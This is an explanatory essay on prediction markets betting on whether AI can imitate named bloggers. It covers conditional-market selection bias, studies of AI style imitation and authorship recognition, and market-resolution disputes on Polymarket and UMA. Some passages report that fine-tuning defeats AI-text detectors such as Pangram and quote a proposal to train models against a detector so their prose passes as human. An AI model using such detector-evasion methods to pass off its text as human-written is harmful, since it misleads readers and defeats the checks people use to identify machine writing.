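Barnett's rules for the Hanson markets are also ambiguous about repeated tests, which matters more for the later deadline. Under the rules, the answer is NO if someone conducted a test "but the results were negative". They don't specify whether a failed test in 2027 would end the 2030 market at once or whether a better AI could still make it resolve YES by passing in 2029. This determines whether traders are betting on the first test or on whether any test in the period succeeds.

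### Who decides to run a test

The chance that an AI passes, given that somebody tests it, is different from the chance that it would pass if somebody ordered a test today. People may decide whether to run a test partly by how they expect it to go. Recruiting 30 readers who know Hanson's work and having them read several long posts takes effort. People are more likely to make that effort after seeing an AI produce an uncanny Hanson essay than after seeing it produce a dull one.

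In a made-up example, there is an even chance that AI systems will be good at imitating Hanson by the deadline, and people are ten times as likely to run a test if the systems are good at it as if they are not.

| | Chance | Chance that someone runs a test | Chance that the AI passes a test | Chance of a test and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good at it | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9.0% |
| AI is bad at it | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |

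There is an 11% chance that the AI is tested (half of 20% plus half of 2%) and a 9.1% chance that it is tested and passes. A conditional market should therefore trade at about 83% (9.1/11), and an unconditional one at about 9%. These are close to Manifold's prices in July 2025. But if someone ordered a test without knowing how good the AI was, it would have only a 50% chance of passing.

Selection can also lower the conditional price. If the people who run tests are mostly sceptics who want to embarrass the AI, so that the 20% and the 2% are swapped, the conditional price should be about 17%, even though the chance that an ordered test would succeed is still 50%.

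The outcome also depends on which tests are published. If a test fails and nobody writes it up, the Hanson market stays at N/A instead of resolving NO. If AI systems pass half of all tests, and organisers publish every pass but only half of the failures, two thirds of the published tests are passes. Repeated tests make a YES even more likely because one pass is enough.

The bets also give people reasons to run tests, and these reasons differ between the two markets. In the Alexander market, people who bet on NO win if nothing happens, so only those who bet on YES gain from organising a test. In the Hanson market, nobody wins without a test, so people on either side have a reason to run one if they expect the result to go their way. With play money, neither reason is strong enough to justify dozens of hours of reading. Curiosity may matter more. Hanania tested readers on imitations of his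 own writing in 2026 and mentions that Alexander had run a blind test of AI art in 2024, so it was plausible that Alexander or Hanson would organise a test himself.

### Evidence and cause

Selection into testing is an example of a problem that Hanson has discussed since 1999. He wants organisations to make decisions using conditional markets, a system he calls futarchy. A company's board, for example, could open one market on the share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the share price if it keeps her, then choose the option with the higher price. The method works only if the gap between the prices reflects the effect of the decision.

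In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that a conditional market estimates P(A|B), the chance of A in the cases where B happens, while a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if she makes B happen. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. In randomised trials, vitamin D seems to reduce deaths only a little. A market on whether a stranger will die should have a much lower price if the condition is a high vitamin D level, even if all the traders think the pills are useless. In the made-up example about Hanson, P(pass|test) is 83% and P(pass|do(test)) is 50%.

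Alexander, the subject of the other market, worked through an election example in Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. In the example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the next American presidential election. Oil would help the economy, and voters would reward the Republicans, who are in power.

| | Chance | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Chance that Republicans win |
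|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

The Democrats' policies add three percentage points of growth with or without oil, but oil is more likely to have been found if the Republicans win. The Republicans win without oil in 37.5% of cases and with oil in 22.5%, so average growth when they win is (0.375 × 2 + 0.225 × 7)/0.6, or about 3.9%. For the Democrats, it is (0.375 × 5 + 0.025 × 10)/0.4, or about 5.3%. The markets would show a gap of 1.4 points, less than half of the true effect. If the link between oil and votes were stronger, the markets could show higher growth under the Republicans.

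Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the prices in the first pair will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, so the first pair will be at 10% and 7% if there is oil, and at 5% and 2% if there isn't. Today's forecast of the Democratic price is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5, or 6.25%, and the forecast of the Republican price is 3.25%, which gives the correct gap of three points. These bets also never need refunding, because both conditional prices exist on the day before the election, whoever wins.

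He admits that the method fails if something traders don't know about on election eve affects the result. For example, millions of voters might each notice that their own finances have improved, and vote accordingly, before any statistics show that the economy is doing well.

That limit would be serious for a test of AI writing. An organiser can try out an AI on a few friends before deciding whether to recruit 30 readers, and traders won't know the results. The test also has no fixed date, so no day can be identified in advance as its eve.

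### When the market makes the decision

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* offers one possible answer to Dynomight. It argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. Hanson recommends either letting the market decide, instead of people with private information, or letting the decision-makers trade so that prices reflect what they know.

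Dynomight replies that the trouble remains even if the market decides. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a conditional market. The coin with the higher price at the close is flipped, and the other market is cancelled. A is the better coin to flip, but traders should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the coin will be flipped and its buyers will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get a refund.

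Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market and announced that he would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders soon pushed B to about 90%, the direction Dynomight had predicted. This result is good evidence that people respond to the incentive, at least when someone has spelled out the rules.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result and attributes it to the order of events. Traders set a price, new information comes out, and then someone decides. He thinks real organisations can avoid this by announcing a decision shortly before they make it, so that nothing new can come out in between.

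Bailey's prices did correct themselves once he had revealed the coin, so a board that looked only at the closing prices would have chosen well. Dynomight therefore described a version in which the closing time is random. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. It is equally likely that the close or the reveal comes first. If the close comes first, B has a 59% chance of heads. If the reveal comes first, a buyer at price *U* either gains 1 − *U*, with a 59% chance, or gets a refund. The fair price before the reveal solves

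½(0.59 − *U*) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − *U*) = 0,

which makes *U* about 74 cents. That is well above the 60 cents for coin A, so if the market closes before the reveal, it picks the worse coin.

Hanson agrees that these prices are misleading too. He proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. Alexander's second pair of markets would help in Bailey's version, where the expected closing price is 60 cents for A and 59 for B. It would fail with the random closing time, because half the time the market would close at the inflated price of 74 cents, which would raise B's expected closing price to about 67.

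Changing the payouts doesn't help either, as Dynomight shows with a short proof. A cancelled bet returns the stake however the AI would have done, so beliefs about the cancelled cases can't affect what a trader is willing to pay. Suppose two traders agree that there is a 12% chance of a test on Hanson's writing and that an AI would pass 81% of the tests that people run. One thinks it would also pass 81% of the tests that nobody runs, while the other thinks it would pass 46% of them. If a test were ordered today, the first trader would give the AI an 81% chance of passing and the second about 50%, but both will pay 81 cents for a YES share.

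Random decisions solve the selection problem, as both bloggers accept. However, they make traders' already weak incentives much weaker. Hanson suggests committing to roll two dice and, if both show a one, to flip a coin to decide whether to change a policy. The dice and the coin are unrelated to the economy or the quality of AI prose, so a price that depends on them reflects only the effect of the decision. But each outcome of the coin flip then has a 1 in 72 chance of counting, so a trader who has spotted a 10-cent error can expect to make only about a seventh of a cent by correcting it. Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market has approved, which has a smaller downside but provides a fair estimate only for leaving things as they are.

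By this stage Hanson and Dynomight agree about the coins but still disagree about how often real decisions can avoid the bad order of events. Dynomight thinks conditional markets are worth having, but that people should treat them with suspicion, as they would observational statistics. That advice seems right for Barnett's question, because traders set the price before a would-be organiser finds out how good the latest AI is and then decides whether to run a test.

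AI forecasters might eventually offer a way around the refunds. Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a market can pay out only on events that people can observe, whereas anyone can ask an AI directly what a decision would cause. The AI could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, such as oil or no oil, and compare the decisions within each one. Nobody yet knows how well this works. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

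### How the two markets ended

There is no known record of either market's final resolution. The last known prices, from July 2025, are 10% for Alexander and 81% for Hanson.

If nobody documented a qualifying test by the end of 2025, the rules required the Alexander question to resolve NO and the Hanson question to resolve N/A. Someone who had bought NO on Alexander at 90 cents would then have made an 11% profit, whether or not an AI could have fooled his readers. The 10% forecast for Alexander would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.01, perhaps only because traders had correctly guessed that nobody would organise a test. The 81% forecast for Hanson would have received no score.

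## Can AI imitate a named writer well enough to pass?

There is no known blind test of AI imitations of Scott Alexander or Robin Hanson. The nearest equivalent is an experiment that Richard Hanania, an American political commentator who publishes on the newsletter site Substack, ran on his own work in May 2026.

### Two articles, six texts

Hanania wrote two short articles and asked Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT to write their own versions of each. In the first, which was about 700 words long, he argued that Graham Platner's likely victory in a Senate primary in Maine showed Democrats following Republicans into populism. The second, at 400 to 500 words, was about the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that policies become hard to undo once interest groups depend on them. Hanania suggested that the housing reforms proposed in the book *Abundance* would test this idea. He then asked people on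 X and Substack to pick the version he had written.

Hanania's prompts supplied much of the content and structure. For the Platner article, he told the AI systems to mention the candidate's scandals, compare him to Trump and conclude that populism wins because voters want it. He also specified the number of sentences in a paragraph. He let the systems add other arguments that he might plausibly have made. He used the first draft each one produced and didn't edit out any giveaways.

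| Article | Readers | Chose Hanania's text | Chose Claude's | Chose ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platner | 613 | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| *Abundance* | 592 | 47% | 38% | 16% |

A reader who guesses among three texts is right 33% of the time. That would have given about 204 correct answers on the first article and 197 on the second, but readers gave about 411 and 278. Luck can't explain either result, so at least some readers could tell the difference.

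It is more useful to compare Claude's texts with a perfect imitation, which would have got as many votes as the real article. Hanania's and Claude's texts together took about 85% of the votes each time, so a perfect imitation would have got about 42%. Claude's got 38% on *Abundance* and 18% on Platner. Among readers who chose one of those two texts, 55% picked the real one on *Abundance* and 79% did on Platner. Two articles are too few to show whether the close imitation or the bad failure is more typical.

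### Who could tell

Readers had some idea of how well they could spot the imitation. On the Platner article, those who were most confident beforehand were right 81% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had no confidence. Readers' confidence after choosing predicted their accuracy even better. Regular readers of Hanania did no better than others on either article.

Age made a large difference on the Platner article. Readers under 25 were right 75% of the time, compared with 30% for those aged 55 to 64 and 17% for those aged 65 and over. Hanania says the older readers did worse than chance, but only 41 readers were aged 55 or over. Guessing would have given them about 14 correct answers and they got between 7 and 12, so they may have been guessing. The pattern was weaker on *Abundance*, where readers aged 25 to 44 did best, at 51%, while those under 25 got 43% and those aged 65 and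 over got 22%.

Many readers' comments show that they judged by content. Claude had added a reference to Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, that wasn't in the prompt. Of the 32 readers who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador in their comments, 22 had chosen the wrong text. One of them cited the dismissive remarks about admirers of strongmen as typical of Hanania. So Claude could add an idea that seemed like Hanania's as well as imitate his prose, at least when Hanania had already provided the main argument.

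### How the result compares with Barnett's rules

Hanania wasn't trying to settle Barnett's markets, whose deadlines had passed, and his texts were much shorter than the rules on Manifold required. He also had Claude write a 3,000-word article on the future of the Republican Party, but he didn't test it on readers. The experiment also didn't test insight, since he had supplied the arguments.

The format also differed, since readers in Test B look for one AI post among genuine ones, while Hanania's readers looked for one genuine text alongside two AI ones. The readers who mistook Claude's text for the genuine one made up 18% and 38% of the total. Both figures are below Test B's pass mark of 60%, but a perfect imitation would also have fallen short, at 42%.

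The results for the two articles give a rough estimate of Claude's chance of passing Test C, which uses pairs of posts. Without ChatGPT's versions, the articles make two pairs. On the most natural reading of the rule, the AI passes if at least 60% of readers make at least one mistake. The chance that a reader gets both pairs right is about 0.79 × 0.55, or 43%, so about 57% of readers would make a mistake. With 30 readers, Claude would pass about four times in ten, or less often if the same people tended to get both pairs wrong. Even these odds are mostly due to Test C's leniency, since four in five readers could tell Claude's Platner article from the real one.

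Because Hanania wrote both articles for the experiment, at least nobody could pick out the genuine text from memory.

### Were the imitations obvious?

A commenter on LessWrong who read the six texts found the right answers completely obvious. Hanania writes flatly and directly, while the AI versions had the slick, clever voice that chatbots use by default. Claude kept listing things in threes and hinting at a foolish majority who had missed the point. The commenter thought that the readers who answered correctly had noticed these habits, and that the others had relied on outdated ideas about what an AI would write. One reader, for example, was sure that no AI could have written Claude's joke comparing Bernie Sanders to a substitute maths teacher having a stroke.

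The commenter argued more broadly that survey results can't replace looking at the texts. If the AI systems had replied with one-line refusals and the survey had produced the same percentages, everyone would have concluded that the survey was flawed. The volunteers had little reason to read three versions of an article carefully, and some may have skimmed.

The survey is still worth trusting, for good reasons. People who find a puzzle easy are more likely to say so, and one of Hanania's own subscribers admitted to getting both articles wrong. People's confidence that they can spot AI prose is also unreliable, because it grows each time they catch a bad example and doesn't shrink when a good one gets past them. In another LessWrong discussion, someone compared this to music fans who were certain they could tell MP3s from uncompressed recordings, and who assumed they were hearing the uncompressed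 version whenever they couldn't.

The two sides can both be right if some people easily spot signs that others miss. Hanania's figures fit this, as do most experiments on AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written personal profiles only 50–52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Professional experience doesn't help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) discusses a study in which 63 university lecturers in Germany recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

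Regular use of AI seems to make people much better at spotting AI-generated text. *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) describes an American experiment in which nine people judged articles, half of them by AI. The four who rarely or never used ChatGPT did about as well as chance. The five who used chatbots almost every day collectively misjudged only one text in 300. The sample is tiny, but the gap is very large. It could explain why Hanania's younger readers did better, if they use chatbots more.

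This matters for Barnett's markets because he required readers who knew the author but did not specify whether they should be familiar with AI. Devoted readers of Alexander who never use chatbots might be easier to fool than people who don't know his work but use chatbots daily. Alexander's audience probably includes many heavy chatbot users, which would have made the AI's task harder.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

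Hanania only prompted the AI systems, relying on what they had already learned about his writing. Another method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one author's work. In an early example, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model that is very weak by today's standards, on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, then showed people Dennett's answer to each alongside four from the model. Experts on Dennett picked the real answer 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers had expected the experts to do far better. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well as the experts.

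Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models all received instructions about content, 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the style. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate.

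Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees were the general readers. To judge style, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better matched its style.

The study's main results are odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For style, the experts' odds ratio for prompted AI was 0.16, which the paper describes as a roughly sixfold preference for human writing. But this figure divides the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the person's, and in a choice between two things that squares the preference. Since 0.16 is 0.4 squared, experts chose the AI's excerpt 0.4 times as often as the human one, or about 29% of the time. Converting all the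 results in this way gives the following shares:

| How often readers chose the AI's excerpt | Experts, style | General readers, style | Experts, quality | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both questions. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers as a whole chose the fine-tuned model's style over the human imitator's more than half the time. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate. Alexander and Hanson have both published far more than enough to train on, and Barnett required only that an AI generate the post, so a fine-tuned model would presumably have qualified. Fine-tuning was probably the best way to try for a YES in 2025.

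However, the AI had to beat other imitators, which is easier than passing for the author. A model can sound more like Rushdie than a creative writing graduate does and still not fool anyone who compares its writing with a real page of Rushdie. The excerpts were also only about a seventh of the length Barnett required for Alexander.

The quality results don't show that readers were fooled either, because someone can enjoy an AI's essay more than Alexander's and still know that Alexander didn't write it. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that this result wasn't new, because earlier tests had already found that people are bad at identifying AI text and slightly prefer it.

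### Writers nobody has heard of

AI systems have probably read a great deal by and about Rushdie. They do much worse when they have to learn a style from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave four models several pieces by an ordinary writer and a summary of what to say next. According to Gupta and Ishihara, the models struggled most with blogs and forum posts, and did better with news articles and emails, which follow stricter conventions.

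Gupta and Ishihara's own experiment, with 100 Amazon reviewers, used newer models from late 2025. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. On the software's measure of style, two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart and two by different people 0.37 apart. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.26.

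Claude Opus 4.5's imitations were an average distance of 0.38 from their targets, about as far as a review by a random stranger, and only 2.5% of them succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, and two versions of GPT-5.2 and a DeepSeek model never did. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to succeed 32.5% of the time, but it copied about 700 sentences exactly from the sample reviews in each set of 200 imitations, compared with 58 that the reviewers themselves had repeated between one group of their reviews and another. Telling it not to copy made little difference.

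The researchers chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, which should have made imitation easier. Even within this group, the more consistent writers were easier to imitate for five of the six models, while an unusual style made no clear difference. If the same is true of bloggers, Alexander's habit of moving between jokes and clinical trials would do more to make him hard to imitate than any of his mannerisms.

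Readers might not have noticed these failures, because the software compares patterns that a person may never see. An imitation that is far from its target by this measure might still fool the reviewer's friends. Gupta and Ishihara also cite research in which more elaborate attacks, using openly available models, fooled authorship-checking software up to 78% of the time.

### People and software as judges

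After the survey, Hanania put his six texts into Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It labelled the four AI versions 100% AI and the two human versions 100% human. Some readers had already done the same, and Hanania removed those who said so from his results. An organiser following Barnett's rules would have had to stop readers from doing this, because a detector can catch an imitation that fools every reader.

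One advantage of software is that it can add up many small clues. Suppose that each sentence is 5% more likely to come from an AI than from the author, and that the sentences are independent. In a 500-word article with 25 sentences, the combined evidence favours the AI by 1.05^25, or about 3.4 to 1. In a 3,000-word post with 150 sentences, it favours the AI by about 1,500 to 1. Real sentences aren't independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but a long post still gives a careful judge much more evidence. Hanania's short articles were probably easier to fake than a full post by Alexander.

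General-purpose AI systems have caught up with specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested both on more than 36,000 documents in *Frontier models need only one text*. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the main finding is that its competitors are just as good. In 2024, GPT-4o was only 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose.

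Fine-tuning may defeat these detectors. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an earlier version of Pangram caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. They found that fine-tuning removed habits such as heavy use of clichés, which had also put off the expert readers. Hanania took comfort that software could still tell his writing from Claude's, but his experiment tested only a prompted Claude, with no attempt to evade detection.

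### Recognising a style and reproducing it

Before the experiment, Hanania had given Claude Opus 4.7 about 500 words of an unpublished essay on the *Iliad*, a subject he had never written about in public, and Claude named him as the author. He was following the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Opus 4.7 could identify her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. FlowingData (2026) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle got similar results with an unpublished science fiction novel and a eulogy for her mother.

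Larger tests confirm this ability. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which the organisers had never made public, and it named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also correctly attributed 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depends on how much of a person's writing the AI is likely to have seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors, and Piper's friends who had published little also went unidentified.

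It is less clear how much of this is due to style. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer in the LessWrong community, asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses at the author of each of five of his recent posts. It put him first every time, but its other guesses were all people in or near that community, many of whom write quite differently. Claude might have recognised the community and then used the subject to choose a name, or it might have recognised Sotala and filled the list with his associates. Another Finn in the community said that Claude kept attributing his own writing to Sotala.

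AI models often wrongly name Scott Alexander when guessing who wrote a text. When Dynomight showed an unpublished post to ten AI assistants, two correctly named Dynomight and five named Alexander. Gemini also guessed Alexander for Piper's column. Many models evidently associate his name with a type of online essay, and an imitation based on such a loose idea of his writing would probably not satisfy his regular readers.

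An AI that reliably recognises a writer may still be unable to imitate him. Opus 4.7 could identify Hanania from 500 words of his writing, but most readers rejected the Platner article it wrote in his style. The LessWrong commenter who had found the imitations obvious gave them back to Opus 4.7, and in a quick test the model seemed to attribute them to Hanania. The imitations apparently had enough of his habits for Claude to name him, though other readers could also notice Claude's own.

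The commenter suggested that a laboratory could use this ability for training. A model would write many imitations, a second model would score how strongly each one pointed to the author, and a detector would score how human it seemed. Training would then reward drafts that scored well on both. The commenter thought that AI prose is easy to spot today because laboratories care more about programming, and that existing models could already do much better. Others on LessWrong were less optimistic, since a computer can check whether a program works but has no comparable check for good writing. The proposed scores would avoid part of that problem because they measure resemblance, which is all that Barnett's three tests measure.

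Some evidence suggests that the chatbot voice makes it harder for a model to imitate a writer. Before a company trains a model to act as an assistant, it has a "base model", which continues whatever text it is given. Dynomight reports that a friend spent a long time getting various models to imitate Dynomight's style, and found that using a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, mattered more than anything else. The same base model also recognised the unpublished post.

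### Newer models

The evidence on models released since Opus 4.7 is informal. In *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, a reporter at the technology newsletter Platformer used Claude Fable 5 to imitate its founder, Casey Newton. The reporter gave Claude nearly six years of posts, a record of Newton's edits and almost a year of the staff's private chat messages. Claude wrote itself a style guide, compared its mediocre first column with real ones, and revised its instructions. It then produced what the reporter considered a pretty good column on White House AI policy, and Newton accepted its first story pitch. It still made about one factual error every two columns, and its jokes in the staff chat fell flat.

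The reporter knew which columns were Claude's, so the test wasn't blind. It still suggests that Hanania's method of using a single prompt and taking the first draft underestimates what AI can do with an archive and a chance to revise.

Other writers are unimpressed by AI imitation. The novelist Robin Sloan admires how quickly Fable adapts to his eccentric computer code, but says that it can't match his prose and that such models may be unable to do so at all. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists a 2026 post by artifex0 about how close models like Fable are to copying Alexander's style, with the answer "Not Very" beside the title.

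## Who decides the outcome, and why do disputes arise?

Hanania could mark his own quiz because he knew which articles he had written. A market on whether an AI can imitate a writer has no answer known in advance, so someone has to judge whether events met the market's rules. The main sites give this job to very different people.

### Creators and staff

On Manifold, where creators normally resolve their own questions, traders can ask in the comments how a creator would treat a borderline case, and regular users learn which creators are careful. But a ruling can surprise people who thought the rules were clear. In 2022 a Manifold market asked how much of Petrov Day would pass before someone used a red button on LessWrong to take down the site's front page. The page went down within hours, because a bug let unauthorised users press the button. The creator decided this didn't count and left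 the market open. The price then moved against traders who had bet on an early takedown, until the creator eventually cancelled the market.

Metaculus tries to catch such problems earlier by having moderators review questions before they open. Its staff then resolve the questions. Even so, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of them, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

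Kalshi also relies on staff. Kota describes an operations team that checks each outcome against the source named in the contract, and an Outcome Review Committee that handles ambiguous cases. Traders know whom to blame for a bad decision and can complain to the federal regulator. But they have to trust a single company, and its staff can check only a limited number of markets by hand.

### How Polymarket settles a market

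Polymarket uses an outside service called UMA, which has its own cryptocurrency token. If the crossword contract from earlier were on Polymarket, it would go through up to four steps, which Polymarket sets out in its documentation:

1. Someone proposes an outcome, such as NO, and posts a bond of typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves NO, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
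3. If someone disputes it, a second round begins with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that too, people argue about the evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of the UMA token then vote for about 48 hours, and each token counts as one vote.

A market that goes to a vote takes four to six days to resolve. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over a short period don't go through this process, because a formula determines the outcome from prices supplied by a data service called Chainlink.

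According to the documentation, anyone can make a proposal, but The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that UMA approved a change restricting proposals to a list of accepted users.

The $750 bond discourages careless proposals. If the reward were $5 and other users caught every mistake, a proposer would need to be more than 99.3% sure (750/755) to expect a profit. But $750 is little to someone with $100,000 at stake, who might pay it for a chance at a vote.

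### Why voters side with the majority

UMA rewards people who vote with the majority and penalises those who vote with the minority. It has to judge votes against the majority because it has no independent record of the correct outcome.

Suppose a voter gains *g* for siding with the majority and loses *l* otherwise, and she thinks there is a probability *p* that the majority will vote YES. Voting YES is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* to her, and voting NO is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. The difference is

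(2*p* − 1)(*g* + *l*),

so she should vote YES whenever *p* is above one half. Her own opinion about what happened matters only as a clue to how others will vote. If she is 90% sure that the right answer is NO but thinks there is a 60% chance that most tokens will back YES, she does better by voting YES.

The system should work because the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to converge on. Voters also commit to their answers in secret and reveal them afterwards, so nobody can copy early votes. Alexander gives two more reasons in Astral Codex Ten. If somebody buys a lot of tokens to force through a false answer, others can profit by voting for the true one and collecting the attacker's penalties. Everyone who holds UMA also has a reason to protect its reputation, because the token would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes.

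These incentives work well when the answer is obvious. When it isn't, voters may converge on something else, such as an earlier ruling, the view of a large token holder, or a hint from Polymarket. During a dispute, Polymarket can publish a clarification that voters are supposed to consider. According to Alexander, they practically always follow it because each expects the others to. In those cases the company effectively decides the outcome, although its terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes.

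Resolution went wrong in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Voters had decided in February 2025 that an apparent agreement didn't count. In March, a group of YES holders tried again when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee appeared and said the answer should be NO. It was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its own recommendation to YES, and 99% of the vote went that way. Alexander considers this the only one of his examples in which the system really broke down. Even a lopsided vote like this one isn't strong evidence for an answer, since voters have a reason to join whichever side is winning.

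### Voters with money at stake

UMA holders can vote on markets they have bet on, and their stake in the bet can easily outweigh the penalty for voting with the minority. Suppose a voter gains $50 if she sides with the majority and loses $50 if she doesn't, and she thinks YES has a 20% chance of winning. By the formula above, voting YES costs her an expected $60 compared with voting NO. But if she owns 20,000 YES shares and her tokens raise the chance of a YES outcome by half a percentage point, voting YES raises the expected value of her shares by $100.

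In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal, whose publisher has a data partnership with Polymarket, compared UMA votes with Polymarket accounts over the previous year. It could link at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

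These figures show that many voters have an opportunity to cheat, but not how often voters with bets changed a result. A voter with a small bet and few tokens would count towards the 300 but could hardly affect the result. The concentration of votes is probably the greater worry, because a handful of people could coordinate without anyone noticing.

Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, and that the system gives authority to many people instead of one decision-maker. In March, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" and promised improvements.

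A voter known as Scout openly defended betting on disputes while voting on them. He argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on research, while those with money at risk look harder for the right answer. He had sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' tokens and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. The group dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. His argument about effort is reasonable, but a person who has bet on YES is motivated to find arguments for YES. Paying voters for careful research would encourage the same effort without the conflict of interest.

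The system has changed little since then, as far as the public documents show. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes new software that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. Polymarket planned to use it for new markets from 2 November, which would make UMA easier to replace. But in late November, Polymarket's documentation still described the same vote by token holders, with no mention of restrictions on voters who have placed bets.

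### Betting on the judge

If the rules are ambiguous, traders have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen. Suppose traders believe there is a 10% chance that an AI clearly meets a market's criteria and a 30% chance that it does something arguable. If a strict judge accepts one arguable case in ten, the chance of YES is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10, so the price would be 13%. If a lenient judge accepts eight in ten, the same beliefs about AI would give a price of 34%.

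Critics conclude that the price of an ambiguous market reflects expectations about the judge more than about the world, and that a serious trader should study the judge's past rulings and opinions. When UMA resolves a market, traders have to predict voters who are trying to predict one another. The problem also affects research. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares methods of detecting insider trading from price movements and betting records, and lists uncertainty about resolution criteria as a problem that none of them addresses.

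More detailed rules don't always help. The rules for a Kalshi market on student loan forgiveness carefully defined how broad the relief had to be, but they also required a law or an executive order. The government then announced forgiveness by another route, and people who had correctly predicted forgiveness lost their money.

Alexander thinks the critics exaggerate. He wrote in January 2026 that Polymarket resolved about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few were bound to produce borderline cases. Apart from the minerals deal, he regards the famous disputes as honest cases of ambiguous rules. He says that the companies already obsess over wording, but that nobody can specify every possible situation in advance.

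He is right that a list of scandals can't show how common they are, but it is also hard to say how rare disputes are, because the available figures count different things. The Journal's 300 disputes were nearly a fifth of the total, which implies about 1,600 in a year. If only 0.2% of contracts led to a vote, there were roughly 800,000 contracts, far more than a thousand markets a month would suggest. A single market can contain many contracts, and most of them probably have obvious answers. The Journal also cites a count of more than 1,150 disputed bets in the first months of 2026, already above the total for 2025.

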